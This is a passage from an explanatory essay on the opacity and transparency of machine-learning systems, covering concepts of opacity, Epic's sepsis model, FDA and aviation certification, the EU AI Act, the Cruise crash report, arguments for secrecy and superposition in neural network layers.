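Creel deals only with opacity that affects skilled people with full access to a system. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) covers a wider range and names three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of skill, and the scale and form of learned models. Philosophers still use her scheme. Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), for example, uses it and mentions COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it proprietary, and its documentation suggests that it isn't especially complex.

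If a system is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, the owner can publish it or, to protect trade secrets, show it to an inspector in confidence. If people lack the skill to understand the system, education, a plainer description or an expert who examines it on their behalf can help. For example, a regulator can employ experts to examine code that most patients cannot read.

Neither remedy does much about scale and form. Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over huge numbers of variables and the way people reason. Developers can use a simpler model or look for tools that summarise the complicated one. If neither works well enough, they can leave the task to people or rely on evidence that doesn't depend on understanding the model. Even partial understanding may not last. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque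 AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers who retrain a model every few weeks may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

Different sources of opacity need different remedies. A law that forces vendors to publish their models would make a program like COMPAS much more transparent, but it would do little to give the X-ray network functional transparency. Many commercial systems are opaque for all three reasons. A vendor can then blame complexity for opacity that is partly its own choice, for example by saying that nobody can explain the model while withholding the test results.

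### In practice and in principle

Much of the philosophical work on opacity starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, and argued that their calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

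Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant. In a weather simulation, an element could be a large step, such as working out the state of the atmosphere at a given hour. There are few enough of these steps for scientists to know something about each, so the simulation no longer looks opaque. An element could also be a single addition. Nobody can know all the additions, but it is doubtful that every one matters. Durán and Formanek had revised the definition so that a process is opaque if a person cannot survey all the steps that justify its result, but Beisbart found this too narrow. He defined a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

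Beisbart's version fits the X-ray network best. Someone who checked all three billion multiplications would have shown that the computer made no arithmetic mistakes, but they still wouldn't know why a particular shadow counted as pneumonia. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif separates how a model operates from what it represents, and compares the elements of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which have no meaning on their own. Humphreys later described deep networks in similar terms. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up his idea of "representational opacity" and concludes that scientists lose some control over a model's outputs when nobody can tell how it represents the thing they are studying.

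Training can be opaque too. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes opacity about a network's predictions from opacity about how it learned, and argues that the second kind remains even with full access to the learning mechanism. The X-ray network's developer knows every line of the training code but may be unable to explain why the network learned to respond to portable machines instead of lungs.

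A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it but lacks the time or the means. It is opaque in principle if no human could ever understand it. Wood and Rebera conclude that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses. The case for opacity in practice is strong. They argue for opacity in principle because training sets part of the program, not necessarily with human oversight, so people may not know which parts came from human instructions and which from the data. This explains why nobody understands such a system now, but it does not show that nobody ever could.

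What people can understand also depends on their tools, since nobody could see bacteria before the microscope. Greif interprets essential opacity more modestly, as a condition that people have no realistic means of overcoming in their actual circumstances, so a system can stop being essentially opaque when better tools arrive. The argument for transparency depends on the claim that learned representations prevent people from understanding how a model works. This claim is therefore easier to defend as a description of current practice than as a permanent fact about neural networks.

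### Transparent to whom

Humphreys' definition rightly mentions a particular person, because two people can have the same documents and differ in how much they understand, and they may also want to know different things. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that writers on the subject have not adequately explained when opacity is a problem, and for whom. In Creel's medical example, a step-by-step account of how a diagnostic network works could help its makers find certain faults, but it would be useless to doctors, who would get more from a short list of the symptoms that most affected the diagnosis.

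For the X-ray classifier, four audiences face four different decisions.

| Audience | Decision | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How to find and fix a fault | The code, weights and training data, and full records of the cases that went wrong |
| Regulator | Whether to allow, restrict or withdraw the product | Its intended use, how the developer tested it, the results for different groups of patients, later changes and reported harm |
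| Clinician | Whether to follow this result for this patient | How often it is wrong, for which patients and machines, and whether this image is unusual |
| Patient | Whether to accept or challenge a decision | That the hospital used software, how much it counted, who is responsible and how to get a second opinion |

Only the engineer has much direct use for the weights. The clinician's question can be answered with a few numbers. Suppose the network flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't. In a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia, 1,000 X-rays would produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag would be right half the time. On a ward where four in ten have it, the same number of X-rays would produce 360 correct flags and 60 false ones, so a flag would be right about 86% of the time. A clinician who knows this can use the result more sensibly,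 and studying the network's internals would not reveal how common pneumonia is on the ward.

Information that helps one audience can be useless to another. A regulator may want a technical file of several hundred pages, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient won't have time to read it. Patients mostly depend on others to read such files, so for them transparency includes being able to find out whether a competent and independent body has examined the system, and what it concluded.

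### Explainability, interpretability and accountability

These words and transparency refer to different things, though writers often use them interchangeably. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output without a separate explanation. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whose work Creel discusses, proposed a strict test: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The X-ray network fails this test because the calculations would take a person most of a century. Creel adds that following a single case does not make the whole model transparent, because that case might take an unusually simple path.

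Explainability is the ability to explain a model's outputs in terms people can understand. For a large network, the explanation usually comes from a separate method applied afterwards, and it may not match what caused the output. Transparency is broader than interpretability or explainability because it also covers the data, the tests and the record of failures. A vendor can keep an interpretable model secret, and a hospital can attach an explanation to every result without disclosing how often the results are wrong.

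*Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) defines an algorithm as transparent when the factors that determine its results are visible to lawmakers, operators, users and the people affected. In the paper, accountability concerns which party must answer for the harm that a decision causes, and it is impossible without a clear understanding of how the algorithm decides. The paper also describes a right to explanation, which entitles an affected person to know all the relevant factors and how they applied in that person's case.

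Accountability depends on some transparency about events and responsibilities, and less on functional transparency. A court can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if nobody fully understands the defect, and investigators assigned responsibility for the death in Tempe without interpreting a neural network. But people do need to know that harm occurred and whose system was involved.

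### Seeing a system and governing it

Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, dispute the assumption that being able to see a system is enough to understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. An organisation can bury an important document under thousands of trivial ones. Disclosure may achieve nothing if the people it exposes are powerful enough to ignore it. It can also leave the work of finding and interpreting information to individuals who have neither the time nor the training. Published code may soon be out of date because the system can change. Even insiders may not understand a system well enough to find its faults. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access could not say precisely where the problem lay.

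Their alternative is to look across a system, at the people, institutions and software that together produce its effects, rather than only inside one component. The Tempe case supports them on this point, because much of what made the test car dangerous lay outside its software.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, accept much of this criticism but argue that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, meaning people who take an interest in a system and can question it. An organisation that shares all its code, procedures and documents is still not transparent if the relevant audience cannot understand them. On this view, several of Ananny and Crawford's objections are to disclosure aimed at nobody in particular. A company that overwhelms a regulator with documents has not made available what the regulator needs, so it does not meet the definition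 of transparency given above.

The reply is weaker against the objection about power. A defendant may fully understand how a bail score works and still have no way to appeal against it. It is clearer to say that transparency provides evidence and that institutions have to provide the power to use it. If the definition of transparency included that power, it could not describe this defendant's situation, in which the information is available but the remedy is missing. Kemper and Kolkman also concede that there are pronounced limits to how transparent an algorithm can become, even with a critical audience. Such an audience also needs funding, which publishing a model does not provide.

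### A published giant and a secret rule

If a developer publishes the weights, code, training data and test results of a model with 70 billion weights, secrecy no longer makes the model opaque, but lack of skill and sheer scale still do. Reading one weight a second would take more than 2,200 years, and the reader would still lack functional transparency. Publication does let outsiders repeat the developer's tests, design harsher ones, search the training data for gaps and check that the version in use is the one the developer tested. A well-staffed regulator might get most of what it needs this way, but a patient or defendant gets almost nothing directly.

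Suppose a vendor keeps secret a ten-line rule that adds up points for a person's age, missed court dates and a few similar facts, and recommends jail above a certain total. The vendor's engineers have complete functional and structural transparency, while the judge and the defendant have neither. Publishing the ten lines would remove most of this opacity within a day. An outsider might even be able to work out exactly how the rule behaves without the vendor's cooperation. If the rule has six questions with four possible answers each, anyone free to submit all 4,096 combinations could do this without seeing the code. Nobody could do the same with the 70-billion-weight model, because it accepts far too many different inputs.

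Even if the rule were published, the defendant would lack run transparency. A clerk may have entered three missed court dates when there was only one. If the rule counts earlier arrests, the score may partly reflect where the police patrol. Creel says people cannot find this kind of problem by examining an algorithm or its code. To contest the score, the defendant would need to see the answers entered in his own case and know how the authorities collected the data behind those answers.

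## What transparency in every activity would require

A company can withhold much more than a model's weights. People decide what a system is for, collect data, train and test the model, install it and later change it, and they may or may not record and share what they did at each stage. The table shows what transparency about all of these activities would require.

| Activity | What to record | Who most needs it | What they can check |
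|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the purpose | The task, users and conditions, and what counts as a right answer | Everyone | Whether a particular use fits the purpose |
| Collecting data | Sources, dates, labelling and which groups are missing | Engineers and regulators | Whether the data resemble the cases the system will meet |
| Training | Code, settings, inputs, data version and discarded attempts | Engineers and auditors | How the developer produced this version |
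| Testing | Test cases, methods and error rates for each group | Regulators and buyers | Whether the claimed performance is real |
| Deployment | Version, alert thresholds and instructions to staff | Operators | Whether the site runs what the developer tested |
| Single decisions | Input, output and what people did with it | The person affected | Whether the facts were right and how much the software counted |
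| Later changes | What changed, why, and which tests the developer repeated | Regulators and operators | Whether the old evidence still applies |
| Incidents | Logs, video and reports of similar cases | Investigators and the public | What went wrong and whether it could happen again |

Practice often falls well short of this, even for fairly simple models. One example is a model that the hospital software company Epic Systems released in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

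### Purpose and data

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's model, which gives each patient a risk score so that hospitals can alert staff when the score is high. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Anyone with the weights could follow this far more easily than a neural network. The model was opaque mainly because it was proprietary and its details were kept secret.

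A statement of purpose should specify who will use a system, on which cases, and what counts as a right answer. "Predicting sepsis" doesn't specify what counts as a right answer. Researchers can define sepsis by signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection, or by administrative labels attached to a patient's record, and a model that does well by one definition may do badly by the other. The statement should also specify when a prediction is useful. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a warning that depends on the order may come too late to help. Wong and colleagues suggest that nonclinical labels and the use of antibiotics as an input may have contributed to the first model's poor results. A physician could have spotted either problem from a one-page description of the model's target and inputs.

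The record of the data should show where they came from, when they were collected, who labelled them and which groups are missing. In US medicine, little of this information reaches the public. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. About 53% of the summaries gave no sample size, 82% did not give the number of sites the data came from, and over 95% left out patient demographics. Only 9% reported whether the developer had checked for differences in performance between groups, such as men and women.

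The FDA may have seen more than these summaries contain, but hospitals and patients cannot check evidence that only the regulator has. Reporting has improved in some ways. About 19% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards had a check for bias, up from 2.5% before, but the share with published results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

### Training and traceability in aviation

Training records should let an engineer rebuild the model. They need to include the code, the settings, the exact version of the data and the attempts that the developer discarded. The discarded attempts matter because if a developer trains 50 models and reports only the best result on a small test set, that result may be due to luck.

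Aviation has the most demanding tradition of this kind. Engineers specify what an aircraft must do, turn this into requirements for each piece of software, and link the source code to the requirement it serves. Suppose one requirement is that an alarm sounds if the landing gear is still up below a certain height. An inspector can find the lines that compare the height with the limit. The inspector can also start from any line and check which requirement it serves, because code that serves none may do something nobody intended.

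Learned weights break this chain because a developer can state a requirement for a network as a whole, but no one can identify a single weight that serves the alarm or any other function. In slides presented to US regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE say that the low-level design a machine develops is not directly traceable to functional needs. SAE International's earlier gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explained why existing aviation standards cannot be reliably used for machine learning.

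Code coverage, one of aviation's standard measures of software testing, also loses its value for neural networks. With ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because a branch that no test has reached may contain a fault. But every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

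The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a replacement called learning assurance. Developers have to document the whole path from raw data to the finished model, show that the data suit the conditions in which the system will fly, and test the model on independent data. They must also put quantified limits on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs. An inspector can then trace the model to its data, and the data to written requirements. The inspector can see how the developer produced the weights, but still not what each weight does. EASA also asks for explanations that suit engineers and pilots, and expects extra safety measures where full insight into a model's logic is impossible.

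EASA does not yet consider this enough for the most dangerous functions. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially refuse learned components at levels A and B, because experience is limited and the industry has no accepted assurance methods. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE also goes no higher than level C, and it covers only models that do not keep learning in use. So European regulators currently act on something close to the conclusion of the argument for transparency at the two most critical levels.

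The rules are unfinished. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is due to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. The standards bodies aimed to publish their document in June 2026, but EUROCAE later listed it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December.

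The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and process, and test results. The function is only level D, meaning that a failure would have minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The case shows that a regulator can accept a network based on such records, but only where a mistake would do little harm.

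### Testing

Test records should include the test cases, the method and the number of each kind of error for each group. With these records, a regulator or buyer can check a developer's claims, ideally by repeating the tests on other data. Epic's model illustrates the risk of hospitals adopting a product before anyone independent has published such a check.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published one in 2021, three years after the model's release. They mainly measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. It detected 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.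 It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

In a hospital with 1,000 patients, these rates would produce about 180 alerts, of which about 22 would be correct, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one real case. The model would miss about 44 other patients with sepsis, or two-thirds of all cases.

Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies covering more than 900,000 cases and arrived at 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures may well have been accurate for its own sites, but they were a poor predictor of performance at other hospitals.

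Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals. Wong and colleagues published the first independent test to cover several hospital systems in February 2026. They cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source for the developer's own performance figures. The new version did better than the old one at all four hospital systems in the study, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

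Even an accurate warning helps a patient only if staff respond to it and would not have acted as early without it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026) looked for evidence of benefit for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and 12 had posted results. Just three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute.

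This count does not show that the other 1,354 devices fail to help patients. Some may have gone through trials that the search missed, since it relied mainly on trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries and on automated searches for publications. Others, such as a device that sharpens scans, may not need a trial that measures deaths. But US rules explain much of the gap. Makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which may itself have had little clinical testing. Publishing test records cannot help if the tests were never done, and in orthopaedics, nearly 23% of cleared AI devices had no reported clinical testing, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*.

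### Deployment and single decisions

A hospital that installs a tested model still affects how well it works by choosing the score that triggers an alert, who receives the alert and what they should do. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second version, hospitals needed to set the alert at a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A patient with a score of 25 would trigger an alert at the Michigan setting but not at Emory's. Staff who move between hospitals and anyone comparing the hospitals' results need to know about these differences.

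Operators also need to know when a system gives no usable score. Epic recommended disregarding the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because early scores proved unreliable. The study therefore excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, so the published AUCs do not cover them. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases at the four hospital systems.

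An affected person can check a single decision only if the operator has kept a record of that run of the system and of what people did next. People often struggle to get even basic information. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated their credit too poor. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria how it had reached that result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the EU as case C-203/22.

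In February 2025 the court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead say how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that the outcome would have been different without a particular unpaid bill. If the company claims that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides whether the company can withhold it.

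Article 86 of the EU AI Act will give people a similar right when a high-risk system seriously affects them. It covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. People will be able to ask the organisation that made the decision what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right is wider in one respect, because it applies even if a human made the final decision. But it doesn't cover an AI system merely because the system is part of a medical device. The explanations people receive under either right may still be inaccurate.

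### Later changes

Developers should record what they changed, why, and which tests they repeated. Operators and regulators can then judge how much of the old evidence still applies. Most safety standards already require manufacturers to control versions and to retest and recertify a system after changes. The National Academies committee expects these requirements to expand, because developers may update a model often and the conditions around it change. In its guidance, EASA asks for an analysis of the effects even when only the hardware running the model changes.

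In US medicine, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. The plan describes what the manufacturer may alter and how it will test the result. The manufacturer then does not need a new application for every update, but the records of those tests matter more because the FDA does not examine each change before release.

A system can also become less reliable even if nobody changes it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's first sepsis model because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population and the model was producing spurious alerts. A log of software versions would have shown no change, so hospitals also need to track how many alerts a model raises and how many are right.

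Old versions can also stay in use for years. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first model, three years after Epic had released a better one. A patient would have had no easy way to find out which version was monitoring them.

### Incidents

After an accident, investigators need the system's logs, its sensor recordings and any reports of similar cases. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

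Cruise had video of all this, but its first written report to the US road safety regulator left out the dragging. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff tried to show the video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the regulator fined the company $1.5 million, and Cruise admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

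As in Tempe, the authorities needed recordings, not an understanding of a neural network. But at first they depended on Cruise to provide the complete video and point out what mattered. Reporting rules are weaker if the company alone decides what to include, so investigators need a right to the original data.

Sometimes there is no record of what a system did. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imagined accident in which a forklift truck's AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Without a log, neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, and the driver may get the blame.

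Many incidents involving medical AI also have causes that an ordinary log could reveal. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times. Three-quarters of the recalls were for software problems, such as lost scans, wrong doses and images sent to more than one patient. They also found 489 reports of adverse events involving only 36 devices. It is hard to tell whether the other 655 were safe or had failures that nobody reported.

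The National Academies committee wants less reliance on this kind of evidence. It argues that manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving the authorities to investigate after people are hurt. Incident records would still be necessary, because tests before release cannot cover every condition.

### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act sets out the broadest range of these duties and divides them by audience. Article 11 requires the developer of a high-risk system to write technical documentation of its purpose, design, data and tests before selling it, and to keep that documentation up to date for the authorities. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires instructions for the organisation using the system, covering the system's accuracy, when it may fail and how to interpret its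 output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it.

These articles cover most of the rows in the table, and they do not require anyone to explain every weight. However, they mainly serve authorities and organisations that use AI, and a patient or journalist can't use them to demand the technical documentation. They also leave room for judgement, since Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough to be used appropriately but sets no measurable standard.

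These duties have been delayed to December 2027 or August 2028, and some older systems may not have to meet them even then. As Orrick explains, a stand-alone system that is on the market before December 2027 will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore use an old credit-scoring model for years without most of this documentation, although the ruling on credit scores already applies to it.

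Lawmakers have also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into separate machinery rules. Ståhl and Romani fear that workers will have weaker protection in the meantime, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could eventually exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The amended definition still includes any system whose failure would endanger people's health or safety. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency also plans separate rules for aviation, which are meant to respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

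For a product like Epic's sepsis model, the closest US equivalent to these duties is a rule on certified health record software. Since 1 January 2025, vendors that supply predictive tools with such software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its purpose, inputs, underlying data, performance and maintenance plans. Hospital staff can see this information, but the rule doesn't require vendors to publish it. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. If adopted, the proposal would remove the most detailed disclosure rule that US hospitals have had for such tools.

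The UK has so far produced recommendations instead of a comparable law. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September by the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator, groups them under three themes: regulation across a product's whole life, responsibility across the health system, and "trust, transparency and predictability". The first theme matters most for activities after release, which a single approval before sale cannot cover. The commission's chairs write that AI must prove its worth and that trust has to be earned. They report that the public wants clear accountability and action on its concerns. The recommendations will create no duty to disclose anything until the government or regulators adopt them.

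### The case for secrecy

Companies and public bodies give several reasons for withholding records. One is that people will game the system by changing how they look to the software without changing what it is supposed to measure. Tax authorities, for example, do not publish exactly what triggers an audit. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that gaming is a real risk only when four conditions hold. The measure must be an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about, people must be able to change the features it uses, the change must be worth it to them, and it must improve their score without making them any more deserving.

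A simple bail rule based on age and missed court dates fails this test. Defendants can't change their age or their past, and although they can avoid missing future court dates, that is what the court wants. Sepsis prediction fails it even more clearly, because patients have nothing to gain from faking their blood results. A credit score that rewards an easy but meaningless change to an applicant's accounts could meet all four conditions. Even then, the lender could disclose the other features and how often its decisions are wrong.

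Without trade secrecy, companies might invest less in developing models, because competitors could copy a model as soon as it appeared. Cofone and Strandburg accept this but say that companies often overstate the argument. A government that commissions a model has already paid for its development. Patents and being first to market can also protect an investment. Ordinary trade secrets tend to leak as rivals take products apart, but a scoring system that runs on its owner's computers may be almost impossible to reverse engineer. Secrecy could therefore protect it for much longer than the investment justifies.

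Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold training data. A hospital can't publish its patients' X-rays and records. Releasing a network's weights may also reveal something about individuals, because a network can memorise parts of its training data. But outsiders can often test a model without seeing those data. In the study of Epic's second version, each hospital system analysed its own patients' data and shared only the results.

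Security arguments for secrecy apply mostly to the weights and to unfixed faults. An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can calculate small changes to a picture that will make the classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers can also find weaknesses without the weights by repeatedly querying a system, so secrecy offers only partial protection. A developer can reasonably give the weights to a testing laboratory and withhold them from the public, but security does not justify hiding the error rates.

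Because these arguments concern particular records and audiences, Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosure in stages. Every organisation that makes important decisions with an algorithm would first publish how its decisions are distributed across social groups, and how often it makes each kind of error for each group. Overall accuracy can hide these differences. Suppose a fraud detector is wrong about 10% of the people in each of two groups, but mostly accuses honest people in the first and mostly misses fraud in the second. Its accuracy is the same for both groups, but the first suffers far more.

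If the figures look bad, the organisation would have to justify them or disclose more, such as a description of the method, the sources of the data or parts of the code. Details that could help cheats or competitors would go only to independent auditors, an expert agency or a court, under a duty of confidentiality. The EU court takes a similar approach to trade secrets in credit scoring.

The proposal deals well with most claims that disclosure must be all or nothing, but it relies on error rates that the developer usually calculates. Epic's own figures for its first model were considerably better than those most hospitals obtained. The first stage therefore also needs outsiders who can repeat the measurement on their own cases. In some fields nobody can measure every error. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply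 that an organisation can at least publish whom it rejects, and that having no error figures should count against a system. Unequal rejection rates are a reason to investigate, but they cannot show how many rejections were mistakes.

Relying on auditors and agencies has its own problems, since a company may choose and pay its auditor, and an agency may lack people who understand both medicine and machine learning. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge these problems. They also acknowledge that a secret system is sometimes the best available option, when nobody can build a sufficiently accurate one that people cannot game once it is disclosed. This exception is much narrower than the one most companies ask for, and it would still let an oversight body examine the system.

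### What can be open while the model stays closed

A developer could provide nearly everything in the table without being able to explain any of the model's weights. People or ordinary software can record a system's purpose, data sources, test results, alert thresholds, update history and incidents. Outsiders relied on records like these to judge Epic's model, Cruise's crash and the Collins network.

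These records can even reveal something about what a model has learned. If a table of image sources led an engineer to suspect that the chest X-ray network was recognising portable machines, the engineer could test it on portable X-rays of healthy lungs. If the network kept reporting pneumonia, the engineer would have found the fault without interpreting the weights.

But the engineer had to suspect the portable machines first. The network may also be responding to something that isn't listed in any table or varied in any test, such as a faint mark left by one hospital's scanner. Records of what people did and how the system has behaved so far can't rule that out. To look for such a fault without first suspecting a particular cause, someone would have to examine what the network computes between the image and the score.

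## Why learned representations are hard to read

Engineers can print out every number that a neural network computes as it turns an X-ray into a score. Even so, according to premise 4 of the argument for transparency, the network's workings remain opaque. One reason is that a layer can encode more kinds of information than it has numbers, so a single number may have no clear meaning. Researchers disagree about how much real networks do this. The disagreement matters for inspection because much of the work on interpreting networks is based on the assumption that the mixed information must first be separated.

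### Units with several jobs

A layer consists of units, often called neurons, and each unit produces one number per input, its activation. A network would be easy to inspect if every unit responded to only one kind of feature, for example one unit to cloudy patches in the lung and another to ribs. Some units come close. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, many units in the first layers respond to curves.

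More often, a network spreads each piece of information over many units, and each unit helps to encode many things. Researchers call this distributed coding. Similarly, a computer screen shows yellow by lighting red and green lights together, and the red lights also help to show orange, pink and white. Someone who could see only the red lights would struggle to say what colour was on the screen.

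*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" for a piece of information that a network represents, and treats each feature as a direction. If a layer has two units, their activations give a point on a plane, and each feature moves that point in a particular direction. One well-known piece of evidence comes from software that encodes each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". The encoding therefore seems to have a direction for gender, although no single number in the list has to represent it.

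Someone who studies units one at a time will find many that respond to unrelated things. A well-known example in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues thought that units with one clear meaning were rare in large language models.

Features can also be hard to name. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that people can understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold might use a chemical structure nobody has yet described. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) see a similar problem in engineering, where networks often solve a design or control task by compressing it into a few quantities that work for the network but obscure the physics. Even a complete list of a network's features might include some that an inspector could not understand.

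### More features than units

Suppose a layer's activations x are the sum of several features, each with a strength a and a direction v of length 1:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

To read how strongly feature i is present, the next layer can take the dot product of x and vᵢ, which means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The dot product of two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The reading is therefore

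x · vᵢ = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum covers every feature j other than i. The first term is what the reader wants, and the rest is interference. Interference vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with two units has room for only two such directions. As *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) puts it for a simple model, features can avoid overlapping only while they do not outnumber the layer's dimensions. Researchers call the packing of more features than dimensions superposition.

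Take an imaginary X-ray network with a two-unit layer that encodes three features: a cloudy patch, a metal marker and a chest drain. Their directions point 120 degrees apart, like the badge on a Mercedes:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, 0.87), v₃ = (−½, −0.87)

Any two of the three feature directions have an overlap of −½, so the reading for the patch is a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃. If each feature is present in 5% of images, independently of the others, at least one of the other two will change this reading in 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% of images.

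The network can remove most of that disturbance by setting negative readings to zero, a common step in neural networks. The table shows the results when each feature that is present has a strength of 1.

| Present in the image | Readings for patch, marker and drain | After setting negatives to zero | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 85.7% |
| Patch only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 4.5% |
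| Patch and marker | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 0.24% |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01% |

The network now stores three features in two units, and errors remain only when two or more features occur together, which happens in about 0.7% of images. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as for an image with none of them.

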